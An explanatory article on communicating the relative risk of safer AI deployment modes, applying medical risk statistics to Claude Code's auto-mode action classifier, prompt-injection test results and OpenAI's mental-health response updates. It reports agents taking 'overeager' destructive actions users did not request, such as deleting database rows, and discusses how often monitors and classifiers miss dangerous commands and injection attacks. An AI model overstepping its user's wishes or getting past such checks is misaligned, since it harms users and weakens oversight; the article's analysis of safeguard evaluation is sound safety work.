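# How AI developers should communicate the relative risk of safer deployment modes

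## What it means to say that one mode is safer

AI developers often offer one product in several deployment modes, which are ways of running the same system that differ in what it may do, which safeguards apply, which tools it can use or which model writes the answers. A developer that believes one mode causes less harm than another has to decide what to tell users. It can publish a percentage, such as "60% fewer harmful actions", say only that the mode carries lower risk, or say nothing and let people choose on speed and price. Each option has a drawback. Readers will assume a percentage was measured, whatever its basis. "Lower risk" is true even of a difference too small for anyone to care about. If the developer says nothing, people who would gladly accept a slower product stay in the more dangerous mode because they don't know the other is safer.

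Modes can differ in several ways. Claude Code, a programming agent, has an auto mode in which a classifier screens each action before it runs. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the classifier is meant to block irreversible and destructive actions. ChatGPT has a Lockdown Mode that cuts the chatbot off from the live web and lets it read only stored copies of pages. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* presents this restriction as a defence against prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in content the system reads and meant to turn it against its user. Sometimes the developer makes the switch itself. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced that conversations with signs of acute distress would go to the company's reasoning models, whichever model the user had picked, and reported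 that these models followed safety guidelines more consistently in the company's tests.

These measures guard against a wiped directory, a stolen document and a bad answer to someone in crisis. "Safer" means something different in each case, so developers need to define their terms before they put a number on it.

### Four ways to compare two rates

Medicine has standard terms for comparing risks. *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect* (Higgins, Li and Deeks, 2024), a chapter of Cochrane's manual for reviewers of medical trials, sets out the basic measures. Each is calculated from two rates of harm over the same amount of use. The rate in the safer mode is r₁, and the rate in the comparator, the alternative it is said to be safer than, is r₀. The table applies these measures to two invented products. The harm is common in the first, such as an agent overwriting a file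 its user wanted, and rare in the second.

| Measure | Formula | Common harm | Rare harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline rate, in the comparator | r₀ | 2 per 100 sessions | 2 per million sessions |
| Rate in the safer mode | r₁ | 1 per 100 sessions | 1 per million sessions |
| Relative risk | r₁ ÷ r₀ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Relative risk reduction | 1 − (r₁ ÷ r₀) | 50% | 50% |
| Absolute risk reduction | r₀ − r₁ | 1 per 100 sessions | 1 per million sessions |
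| Number needed to treat | 1 ÷ (r₀ − r₁) | 100 sessions | 1,000,000 sessions |

The last measure, the number needed to treat, has a medical name that fits AI badly. Here it means the number of sessions that would have to move to the safer mode to prevent one harm on average.

Both developers could truthfully advertise a 50% reduction. For a user who runs ten sessions a day, switching modes would prevent about one lost file every ten days with the first product, but only one harm in roughly 274 years with the second. If the second product's safer mode is noticeably slower, most people would reasonably not bother with it. But its developer may be considering ten million sessions a day, across which the same switch would prevent ten harms daily, an enormous number if each harm is a death. Whether a tiny absolute reduction matters therefore depends on how bad the harm is and how much use the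 speaker has in mind.

The same thing happens with real data. *The number needed to treat* (Cook and Sackett, 1995) compares two groups of patients taking drugs for high blood pressure. The drugs cut the five-year risk of stroke from 20% to 12% in the group with moderate hypertension and from 1.5% to 0.9% in the group with mild hypertension, a relative reduction of 40% in both. A doctor would have to treat about 13 patients in the moderate group for five years to prevent one stroke, and about 167 in the mild group.

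Relative measures are still worth keeping because relative effects vary less from one setting to another than absolute effects do, according to empirical evidence cited in *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024). If that holds for a given safeguard, a developer can estimate the relative reduction once and let each customer multiply it by their own baseline. Cook and Sackett do this for a patient at half the usual risk, and the number needed to treat doubles from 12.5 to 25. The method depends on the relative reduction staying constant, which it may not do for AI safeguards. A check that catches careless mistakes but misses deliberate attacks will remove a large share of the harm in an office where nobody is attacking, but a much smaller share where someone is.

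Relative changes can also mislead because their size depends on which event is counted. A drop from 2 harmful sessions per 100 to 1 can be correctly reported as a 50% fall in harmful sessions or as a rise of about 1% in harmless ones, from 98 to 99. Higgins and colleagues advise reviewers to decide which event they will count before they analyse the data, and as a rule of thumb to choose the less common one.

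The usual advice in medicine is to report both relative and absolute effects. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the commentary on the main reporting guideline for randomised trials, recommends this partly because clinicians and lay people tend to overestimate a benefit when they see only the relative figure. However, according to *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios*, earlier reviews found that only 8% to 20% of published trials reported both, and that the absolute measure was usually the one missing.

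### How sure the number is

The table above uses true rates, which in practice are unknown and have to be estimated. If the developer of the first product runs 1,000 test sessions in each mode and counts 20 harms in the comparator and 10 in the safer mode, the estimated reduction is 50%. But the 95% confidence interval for the relative risk runs from about 0.24 to 1.06, so the data are consistent with anything from a 76% reduction to a 6% increase. With 10,000 sessions in each mode, and 200 harms against 100, the interval for the reduction narrows to between 37% and 61%. For the rare harm, the developer would need ten million sessions in each mode just to expect 20 and 10 harms, and the interval would still be too wide to be of much use.

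The 95% in a 95% confidence interval describes the method: if it were applied to many repeated samples, 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true value. This is easy to misread as a 95% chance that the true value lies inside this particular interval. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found such errors common among students, researchers, clinicians and teachers of statistics. The review excluded studies of the general public, but there is little reason to expect chatbot users to do better.

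The method is also reliable only when the data are free of bias. If the test sessions look nothing like real use, a larger test gives a narrower interval around the wrong number. The interval also has to be for the difference between the modes. The CONSORT commentary lists reporting an interval for each group but none for the difference as a common error, which leaves the reader to guess whether the difference is real.

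### When testers find no harm at all

Developers like to report that they observed no harm, but that result also has a confidence interval. If the true rate of harm is p, the chance that n independent sessions all pass without harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. That value is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and that of (1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 sessions without harm, the upper bound is about 1%, and lowering it to one in a million takes about three million sessions without harm.

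The rule comes from a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) revived it for surgeons who were claiming zero deaths or complications in their own keyhole operations, and advises using it for samples larger than 30. AI testers have begun to use it to plan their tests. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark of agent reliability, estimates that supporting a claim of damage in under 1% of runs takes a few hundred runs in each test condition, with no failures.

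A clean run, in which no prompt produces the harm, is weaker evidence that a safeguard has halved the harm's rate when the harm is rare. Kaur (2026) calculates how much weaker in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. If the original rate is 1 in 100, 138 clean prompts double the odds in favour of the halved rate, and 458 multiply them by ten. Kaur uses these small numbers to argue against people who dismiss safety benchmarks altogether. If the original rate is 1 in 1,000, however, a clean run of 520 prompts, the size of the public test set AdvBench, is only about 1.3 times as likely under the halved rate as under the original one. Once the harm is rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean prompts are too few to double the odds.

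The rule of three bounds a single rate, and dividing two such bounds does not measure relative risk. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that comparing options on this basis can be incoherent. Suppose a tester runs 300 sessions in the old mode and 3,000 in the new one, and sees no failures in either. The bounds are 1% and 0.1%. Dividing them suggests a 90% reduction in risk, but that figure comes entirely from testing the new mode for longer.

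Relative risk cannot be calculated when the comparator has no events, because the formula divides by zero. Higgins and colleagues say that a trial with no events in either arm provides no information about relative risk, and reviewers leave it out of the pooled estimate. Schünemann and colleagues give an example from nine trials of compression stockings on long flights. The stockings cut symptomless blood clots by 90% (relative risk 0.10, 95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.26). But none of the 2,821 people in the trials had a clot with symptoms, had a clot reach the lungs, or died, so the table lists those outcomes as "not estimable". A developer that has counted thousands of policy-breaking answers but no injuries is in the same position, and cannot assume without further evidence that a percentage reduction in those answers also applies to injuries.

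This arithmetic assumes independent trials. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) includes an audit of zero and near-zero results in AI developers' documents. One result came from repeated runs of a single task, and another counted tasks that the model had each tried many times, so neither count can be used as n in the rule of three. The audit looked specifically for zeros, so it doesn't show how common the practice is. The same problem occurs in fertility trials, where a woman may go through several treatment cycles and researchers sometimes wrongly count the cycles instead of the women. Likewise, treating 500 sessions from one user as independent will usually make the interval too narrow. A "0%" reported without a denominator or a rounding rule is worse still, because the count may not have been zero.

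### The parts of a complete claim

Here is what a comparative claim looks like with nothing missing, using the invented figures from above:

> The agent overwrote a file the user wanted to keep in 1 of every 100 sessions with the action check on, and in 2 of every 100 with the check off and no other safeguard. That is a 50% reduction (95% confidence interval 37% to 61%). The data come from 10,000 sessions in each mode, among adults with paid accounts, from January to June.

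Medicine asks for more than this. The *CONSORT 2025 statement* has 30 items, among them a description of the comparator full enough for someone else to replicate it, the dates of follow-up and the number of people analysed in each group. The tables that Schünemann and colleagues prescribe are shorter, but they too state the population, the comparison, the risk without the treatment and the certainty of the evidence. No release note will carry 30 items. Six are hard to do without:

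1. The comparator. An agent with an automatic check may look much safer than one with no check at all, and no safer than one whose user reads and approves every action.
2. The harm counted, in enough detail that two people with the same logs would arrive at the same count.
3. The exposure, meaning the amount of use over which the developer counts harm: messages, sessions, hours or users. If the safer mode halves the harm per session but needs twice as many sessions to finish a job, the harm per job has not changed.
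4. The population. Professional programmers and first-time users start from different baselines and make different mistakes.
5. The period. Developers update their models and attackers learn, so a reduction measured in spring may be out of date by autumn.
6. The uncertainty: an interval for the comparison itself, with the raw counts behind it.

A developer that says "lower risk" instead of giving a percentage no longer has to report an uncertainty interval, but it still needs grounds for thinking the difference is real. Users will still want to know which harm has become less likely, for whom, and above all compared with what.

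## Safer than what: the choice of comparator

In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, a classifier screens those actions instead. Whether auto mode is safer depends on what the user would otherwise have done, and Anthropic has changed its comparator over time. *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the launch announcement of March 2026, compared the mode with running the agent without any permission checks. By August, when Anthropic made auto mode the default on several of its plans, the company was saying that the mode was at least as safe as an average user clicking through permission prompts.

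The August claim is much bolder. Almost any working check is better than none, but a developer can't say that software is better than a person until someone has measured how well the person performs.

### An average user clicking through prompts

Anthropic hired 1,053 paid professional testers through a research vendor and had them do coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous ran. The testers blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and that testers blocked 6 that auto mode allowed.

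| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The harm here is a missed command. People missed 910 and auto mode missed 116, so the relative risk is 116 ÷ 910, or about 0.13, and the relative risk reduction is 87%. Because the testers and the classifier judged the same commands, the interval for that reduction should be calculated for paired data, which gives 85% to 89%. Anthropic doesn't state how many different commands the vendor used. If the vendor drew on a short list, many of the classifier's 1,053 verdicts are near-repeats and the true interval is wider.

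The 87% reduction is per dangerous command. The reduction per session is the same only if dangerous commands come up equally often in both modes. If the agent attempted twice as many in auto mode, the reduction per session would be about 75%. Readers also can't calculate an absolute reduction from the study, because the vendor planted exactly one dangerous command in every session, and real agents propose them at an unknown, presumably much lower, rate.

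If nobody had checked the commands, all 1,053 would have gone through, and auto mode's reduction would have been 89% instead of 87%. Comparing auto mode with the average user in this study is therefore almost the same as comparing it with no safeguard. If the testers represent real users well, manual approval was doing very little for most people, and Anthropic was right to look for something better. If they don't, the 87% figure could be far too high.

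The testers may have been less careful than people at work. A tester in a borrowed environment has nothing to lose if a folder disappears, and cannot know, as the project's owner might, that it holds the only copy of last year's data. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated usually try harder, and the vendor used commands that were clearly dangerous, whereas a real agent's bad idea often looks like a reasonable next step. The obvious danger probably helped both the testers and the classifier. The published figures are not enough to work out the net effect. Repeating the experiment on volunteers' own projects, with the planted command still unable to run, would better show how careful people are at work.

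Session length also affects the comparison, though it changes the headline figure less than one might expect. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Auto mode therefore goes from catching about 5 times as many dangerous commands as the testers to about 18 times as many, but its reduction in missed commands only goes from 87% to 88%, because testers were already missing most of them at the start. Anthropic attributes the testers' decline to longer sessions, but that may not be the cause. Testers who click quickly get through more prompts, so those who reached a fiftieth prompt may have been hastier from the beginning.

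Anthropic also cites users' 97% approval rate for permission prompts in Claude Code as evidence that they are inattentive. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because most prompts are for routine commands, which a careful user would approve too. If 1 prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a user who approves 97% of prompts could be rejecting every dangerous one, along with 29 harmless ones per 1,000. Better evidence is that the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude submits for approval, so they do push back when a request seems worth reading. But approving a plan differs from approving a single command, and a plan may need changes for reasons unrelated to safety.

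Outside the study, many users don't see the prompts. Anthropic reports that 49.5% of active users of the command-line version of Claude Code had written a rule allowing some commands to run without asking, that 62% had either turned off the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. A claim about how the new default affects all users should therefore compare it with a mix of people who read prompts badly and people who have arranged not to get them. Using that comparator would barely change the 87%, given how little the testers caught, but it would matter a lot if real users were more attentive than the testers.

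### Manual approval in real sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action that caused it. Severity 7 means something like deleting rows from a production database. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a harmful action at severity 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions, a rate 62% lower. Anthropic reports that the gap held at every severity level it tested.

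This is evidence about damage done in real projects, which the tester study couldn't provide. But it is much harder to interpret, mostly because the 6.3% and 2.4% are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic hasn't published how often the pipeline flags a session in either mode.

Suppose the pipeline flags 1 in 100 manual sessions, and so finds serious unrequested harm in 63 of every 100,000. If it also flags 1 in 100 auto mode sessions, the figure for auto mode is 24 per 100,000, and the 62% reduction stands. If it flags 3 in 100 auto mode sessions, the figure is 72, slightly worse than manual approval. If it flags only 1 in 200, the figure is 12, and the reduction is 81%. All three cases are consistent with what Anthropic published. These figures also exclude any harm in unflagged sessions, the amount of which is unknown. To get a rate per ordinary session, Anthropic would need the flagging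 rate for each mode and a random sample of unflagged sessions, graded in the same way.

The number of flagged sessions is missing as well, so nobody outside the company can compute an interval. If each mode had 1,000 flagged sessions, for example, the interval for the reduction would run from 40% to 76%.

Users also picked their own mode, which can bias the comparison. In December 2026, Anthropic's product documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, still listed manual mode as best for sensitive work and unfamiliar code. Users who already thought that way in May would have kept manual approval for their production databases and used auto mode for routine jobs. Manual sessions would then contain more production-level harm even if both checks worked equally well. In the same way, a drug can seem to kill people because the sickest patients get it.

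Self-selection could also make the 62% understate the reduction per unit of work. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default, so a session in auto mode may hold far more work, and more chances for something to go wrong, than a manual one. Anthropic could have resolved much of this uncertainty when it changed the default in August by randomly choosing which accounts switched first and comparing the two groups for a few weeks.

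The grader also makes errors. If it makes the same errors in both groups, the real reduction is probably larger than the measured one. Suppose it wrongly marks 1 harmless session in 100 as seriously harmful, whichever mode the session ran in. The true rates would then be about 5.4% and 1.4%, and the reduction about 74%. Errors that differ between the modes are more worrying. The classifier is also a model, and if the grader misses the same kinds of harmful actions, it will overlook the ones the classifier let through. Auto mode would then look safer than it is. Having people grade a few hundred sessions, without telling them the mode, would show how large this effect is.

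Both studies favor auto mode, and they don't share the same main weakness. Self-selection could skew the session data but not the tester study, while testers who don't care about the code could skew only the tester study. Auto mode is therefore fairly likely to be safer than typical manual approval, at least for the kinds of harm the studies counted, but their agreement doesn't make either percentage a good estimate of how much safer.

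### No safeguard at all

For prompt injection, Anthropic compared auto mode with running the models without permission checks or additional safeguards. It commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside testing firm, to run 72 attack scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Without the protections, the average success rate against the latest Claude models was 0.09%. Although the result appears in an announcement about beating manual review, the test included no human reviewer, so it does not show how auto mode compares with one.

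With auto mode, none of the 720 attempts succeeded, which by the rule of three only puts the true rate below about 0.42%. That upper bound is more than four times the 0.09% rate without auto mode, so the result is compatible with auto mode stopping every attack, making no difference, or even making things worse. The drop from 0.09% to zero therefore does not establish a 100% reduction.

If auto mode did nothing and the success rate stayed at 0.09%, the chance of seeing no success in 720 attempts would still be about 52%. Combining the models helps a little. The 0.09% average has to come from more than one model, because a single success in 720 attempts would be 0.14%. Two successes in 2,160 attempts on three models would round to 0.09%. With 2,160 attempts in auto mode and no success, the upper bound falls to 0.14%, which is still too high, and the chance of that result if auto mode did nothing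 is about 14%. Trajectory Labs would have needed more than 3,300 attempts without a success to bring the bound below 0.09%. Even that assumes the baseline is known exactly, but it is based on only about two successes.

All of this assumes that the attempts are independent, but ten runs of one scenario are not. In the extreme case, where a scenario works either every time or never, the test has only 72 independent trials and the upper bound rises to about 4%. The correct upper bound lies between 0.4% and 4%, depending on how much a model's behaviour varies from run to run.

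The test was large enough to detect a reduction when more attacks succeeded to begin with. Trajectory Labs ran the same scenarios against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, a rival programming agent. With full access, 19.03% of the attacks succeeded without review and 5.83% succeeded with Codex's automatic review switched on, a fall of 69%. Those percentages correspond to 137 and 42 successes out of 720, and the interval for the reduction runs from 57% to 78% if the attempts are independent. (OpenAI updated the review feature shortly before Anthropic published, and Anthropic notes that the update could change the results.) So the test can establish that Codex's review mode reduces successful attacks, but not that Claude Code's does, because the Claude models were already so hard to attack.

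Anthropic's announcement also compares auto mode's zero with Codex's 5.83%. Most of the difference in this test comes from the underlying model, though a reader could easily credit all of it to auto mode. Claude without the mode was already at 0.09%, far below GPT-5.6 Sol with its review on. The comparison may matter to someone choosing between Claude Code and Codex, but it doesn't help a current Claude Code user decide whether to leave auto mode on.

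Even for a single model, the baseline depends on the test. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* (2026) reports figures from Anthropic's own system card for Opus 5, the document a developer publishes with a new model. Across 129 browser scenarios, attacks succeeded 3.7% of the time without the safeguards and never with them. If the safeguards did nothing and each scenario is counted once, a result of zero would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. For Sonnet 5, whose rate without the safeguards was 0.93%, it would happen about 30% of the time. A result of zero is therefore decent evidence that the safeguards reduced successful attacks on Opus 5, but almost no evidence that they did so for Sonnet 5.

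The no-safeguard comparator also changes with every release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test the company reported. As models get harder to attack, safeguards have less risk to remove, so a percentage reduction measured on last year's model will tend to overstate the benefit of the safer mode. A new model need not improve on every harm at once. In agent tests without the production safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic evaluated.

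The day after the August announcement, Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about the security of AI agents, accepted that auto mode is better than asking people to approve actions all day. But Willison pointed out that it had still let through 11% of the planted commands, and wanted more independent confirmation on prompt injection. That assessment seems about right, because the evidence against approving actions out of habit is reasonably good, while the injection result shows a very low rate of successful attacks but doesn't show that auto mode was the cause.

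### A user who reads every prompt

In March, Anthropic had been more cautious about comparing auto mode with people. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a test on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which an agent at the company had gone beyond what its user wanted. Auto mode let 17% of them through. The company wrote that whether this is acceptable depends on the comparison. It called auto mode "a substantial improvement" for people who skip all checks, but "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve every action themselves.

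The 17% figure means that nine of the 52 actions got through. With so few cases, the textbook interval is unreliable because it assumes that the estimate follows a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends Wilson's method or a Bayesian interval instead. Wilson's method gives a range from 9% to 30%. Compared with a user who skips all checks and so lets all 52 actions through, the reduction is 83%, with an interval from 70% to 91%.

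We can't compute a percentage for the comparison with a careful user, because Anthropic didn't measure careful users on these actions. This sample couldn't have been used to measure them fairly either, because it includes only actions that a person caught. Anthropic collected the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards.

In the August study, testers blocked 143 of the planted commands, and auto mode let through 6 of those, or about 4% (interval 2% to 9%). If a careful user is someone who would have blocked the command, this suggests roughly how much protection they would lose by switching to auto mode, at least for commands as obvious as these. The loss is probably larger for subtler commands. Auto mode blocked 96% of the commands that testers caught but only 88% of those they missed, which suggests that commands that are hard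 for people to catch are somewhat harder for the classifier too.

Auto mode missed 11% of the planted commands, so switching to it would increase misses if the reviewer it replaces catches more than 89%. It misses 78% fewer commands than a reviewer who catches half of them, and 56% fewer than one who catches three quarters. Replacing a reviewer who catches 95% would more than double the misses. The advertised reduction could therefore be anything from 87% to a negative number, depending on the reviewer used for comparison, even though the classifier's performance is the same in every case.

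The mode's own miss rate depends heavily on the test. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested it on deliberately ambiguous tasks and found a much higher miss rate, which they attributed to the different workload. The drop from 17% in March to 11% in August is no evidence that the mode improved, because the March figure comes from real overeager actions and the August figure from planted commands.

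It is unclear how many users are careful, or whether those who are careful in one task are careful in others. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't. The survey relied on volunteers describing their own habits, so the exact share may be off, but it suggests that asking users whether they are careful is a poor way to identify careful reviewers. A user who reads every line of code may wrongly assume that Anthropic's average user doesn't represent them.

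The same person also checks some tasks more closely than others. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, and found that how closely people check an agent depends on trust, time pressure, the importance of the task and what could go wrong. If people check the most dangerous actions most closely, then tests on people with nothing at stake are least informative about those actions, and an average over all prompts would understate how well human review works where harm is severe.

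Instead of reading every prompt, a conscientious user can also write rules in advance about what the agent may do. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions under different arrangements. Rules that users wrote themselves blocked less overreach than either approving each action or leaving it to an automatic reviewer. This is only one experiment, described second-hand, but it suggests that an alternative that takes more effort from the user is not always a safer comparator.

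### Whose alternative counts

A developer that offers a mode as an option can address each group separately, as Anthropic did in March, but changing the default also switches people who never made a choice. According to Anthropic, by December auto mode was the starting mode on every plan for interactive sessions in the current version of Claude Code. The average user is a sensible comparator for the company's decision to change the default, because the company is responsible for the total harm, but can be a poor comparator for an individual user.

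Suppose 1,000 people each face one dangerous command. Of these, 900 behave like the testers in the August study, and the other 100 are careful and miss only 5%. Together they miss about 783 commands before the switch and about 110 afterwards, a reduction of 86%. But the careful group's misses rise from 5 to 11. The company can truthfully announce that the switch prevented most of the harm, even though it more than doubled the harm to careful users.

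Anthropic addresses this by ending the August announcement with a recommendation that users review Claude's actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. The advice is good and fits the March post, but it also means that the claim about the average user doesn't extend to the work where mistakes do the most harm. A reader who stops at the headline will miss that limit, which Anthropic could state in one line: "Safer than clicking through prompts, but no replacement for reading them when the stakes are high."

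Another comparator, easily overlooked, is the same mode before its latest update. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested Anthropic's auto mode with synthetic attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the mode in response. On attacks that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. The 2% applies to a much larger group. If the old version missed 12 attacks in 100, the new one would catch 6 of those but miss nearly 2 of the other 88. Over all of Apollo's attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, a 42% reduction. Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as a miss rate for real traffic. The 42% needs a similar warning, because it measures how much the mode improved, not whether anyone should prefer it to manual approval.

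The table collects these comparisons. The intervals assume independent cases. The percentages can't be compared with one another because the tests count different events.

| Auto mode compared with | Measure | Resulting percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Average user, played by paid testers | Planted dangerous commands missed: 116 against 910 | 87% fewer (85% to 89%) |
| Nobody checking, same commands | Planted dangerous commands missed: 116 against 1,053 | 89% fewer |
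| Manual approval in real use | Flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm: 2.4% against 6.3% | 62% lower among flagged sessions; unknown per ordinary session |
| Latest Claude models without safeguards | Successful prompt injections: 0 of 720 against an average of 0.09% | No reduction established |
| Opus 5 without safeguards, in a browser | Successful prompt injections over 129 scenarios: 0% against 3.7% | 100% observed; true size uncertain |
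| Skipping all checks, March version | Real overeager actions missed: 9 of 52 against all 52 | 83% fewer (70% to 91%) |
| Careful user who reads every prompt | Not measured | None; "arguably a regression" |
| Auto mode before the update | Synthetic attacks missed: 7% against 12% | 42% fewer |

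## Which harm is counted: bad responses and injured people

In October 2025, OpenAI announced that an update to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, had led to 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's desired behaviour in conversations about mental health. The worry is that such conversations will leave someone more deluded or closer to suicide. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) counts responses that don't fully comply with the company's guidelines, which it reviewed with outside experts. It doesn't count people who came to harm, so its measure is a proxy outcome, something measured in place of the harm itself.

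The proxy also groups together failures of very different severity. An answer that omits a crisis line may count the same as one that affirms a user's delusion. If the old model gave 90 minor bad responses and 10 grave ones, an update that removed 65 of the minor ones would reduce bad responses by 65% but leave all 10 grave ones.

OpenAI has since replaced this model several times, so the figures no longer describe a model that users can choose. They are still worth examining because OpenAI published three different measurements of the same update.

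### Three measurements of one update

The first measurement was OpenAI's estimate of the rate of bad responses in live traffic. For the second, psychiatrists and psychologists rated more than 1,800 responses to challenging conversations. The third was an automated test with over 1,000 challenging conversations in each area. OpenAI reported the automated test results as the share of responses that complied, which rose from 27% to 92% for psychosis and mania, from 77% to 91% for self-harm and from 50% to 97% for emotional reliance. The table converts these shares to failure rates so that all three columns show reductions in bad responses.

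| Area | Live traffic, against GPT-5 of August 2025 | Clinicians' ratings, against GPT-4o | Automated test, against the previous GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% fewer | 39% fewer (677 responses) | 73% to 8%: 89% fewer |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% fewer | 52% fewer (630 responses) | 23% to 9%: 61% fewer |
| Emotional reliance on AI | About 80% fewer | 42% fewer (507 responses) | 50% to 3%: 94% fewer |

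The headline range of 65–80% comes from live traffic. If OpenAI had led with the clinicians' ratings, the range would have been 39–52%. The update improved responses about self-harm the most according to clinicians, but the least on the automated test.

The comparators also differ, which makes the disagreement worse. The 65% reduction is relative to the earlier GPT-5, while the clinicians compared the October update with GPT-4o. An earlier OpenAI post, *Helping people when they need it most*, reported that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer non-ideal responses than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies, so the clinicians should have found the larger reductions. Cutting bad responses by 25% and then by another 65% would be a 74% reduction from GPT-4o, but the clinicians found 39%. Working backwards from their figure, the October update would have cut bad responses by at most 19% from GPT-5. These numbers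 come from different conversations and perhaps different definitions, so neither calculation is a serious estimate, but the mismatch shows that the percentages can't be reliably combined.

OpenAI credits the live 65% figure for self-harm to both the updated model and additional safeguards, so a business that used the model without those safeguards couldn't count on the same result.

The clinicians' samples were also fairly small. OpenAI didn't publish how many of the 677 responses came from each model or how many were bad, so nobody outside the company can calculate a confidence interval. If each model wrote half the responses, and half of GPT-4o's were bad, the 95% confidence interval for the 39% reduction would run from about 26% to 50%. If only a fifth of GPT-4o's responses were bad, it would run from about 13% to 57%.

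Clinicians also often disagreed with each other, reaching the same verdict on a response only 71–77% of the time. If the disagreement is random, it shrinks the measured reduction, as grading errors could in Anthropic's session data. Suppose each clinician independently misjudges 15% of responses, whether good or bad. Any two would then agree about 75% of the time, close to the rate among OpenAI's clinicians. If the true rate of bad responses fell from 40% to 10%, a 75% reduction, these clinicians would report a fall from 43% to 22%, a reduction of only 49%. Random error may therefore explain some of the gap between the clinicians' results and the live figures, and the update may have reduced bad responses by more than the clinicians measured. But if clinicians have different views on how to answer someone with a delusion, there is no single true rate to recover, and the percentage depends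 on whose standard OpenAI adopts.

### Conversations chosen because models failed them

About 1 message in 10,000 shows possible signs of psychosis or mania, so a random sample of 1,000 messages would probably contain none. OpenAI instead built its automated tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) states that the resulting error rates don't represent average traffic.

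That warning covers the absolute rates, but the relative reduction may be inflated too. For example, an old model might handle delusions badly and roleplay well, and a new one might do the reverse, with each failing in 1 conversation in 100. A test built from the old model's failures would consist of conversations involving delusions. The new model would pass nearly all of it, even though the two models' overall failure rates are the same.

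An outside test gives some reassurance that models' responses are improving. Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 model variants released between May 2024 and July 2026. It found that newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis, but still sometimes struggled with creative writing and roleplay about suicide. A test made up only of obvious crises would miss that weakness.

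The same models can get different results when they are scored again. In November 2025, OpenAI rescored the August and October versions of GPT-5 for its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025). The table shows both models' failure rates in the two documents.

| Test | Published in October | Published in November |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 72.7% to 7.4%: 90% fewer | 74.9% to 5.6%: 93% fewer |
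| Emotional reliance | 49.3% to 2.4%: 95% fewer | 31.2% to 1.4%: 96% fewer |
| Self-harm, intent | 12.6% to 6.7%: 47% fewer | 10.7% to 10.7%: no change |
| Self-harm, instructions | 19.5% to 11.0%: 44% fewer | 14.2% to 5.7%: 60% fewer |

The reductions for mental health and emotional reliance held up well, but a 47% reduction for self-harm intent disappeared in about two weeks. Neither self-harm row matches the 61% reduction implied by the October announcement. Someone citing a single figure for the reduction in bad responses about self-harm could therefore find support in OpenAI's documents for figures ranging from zero to 65%.

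### How many bad responses the update prevented

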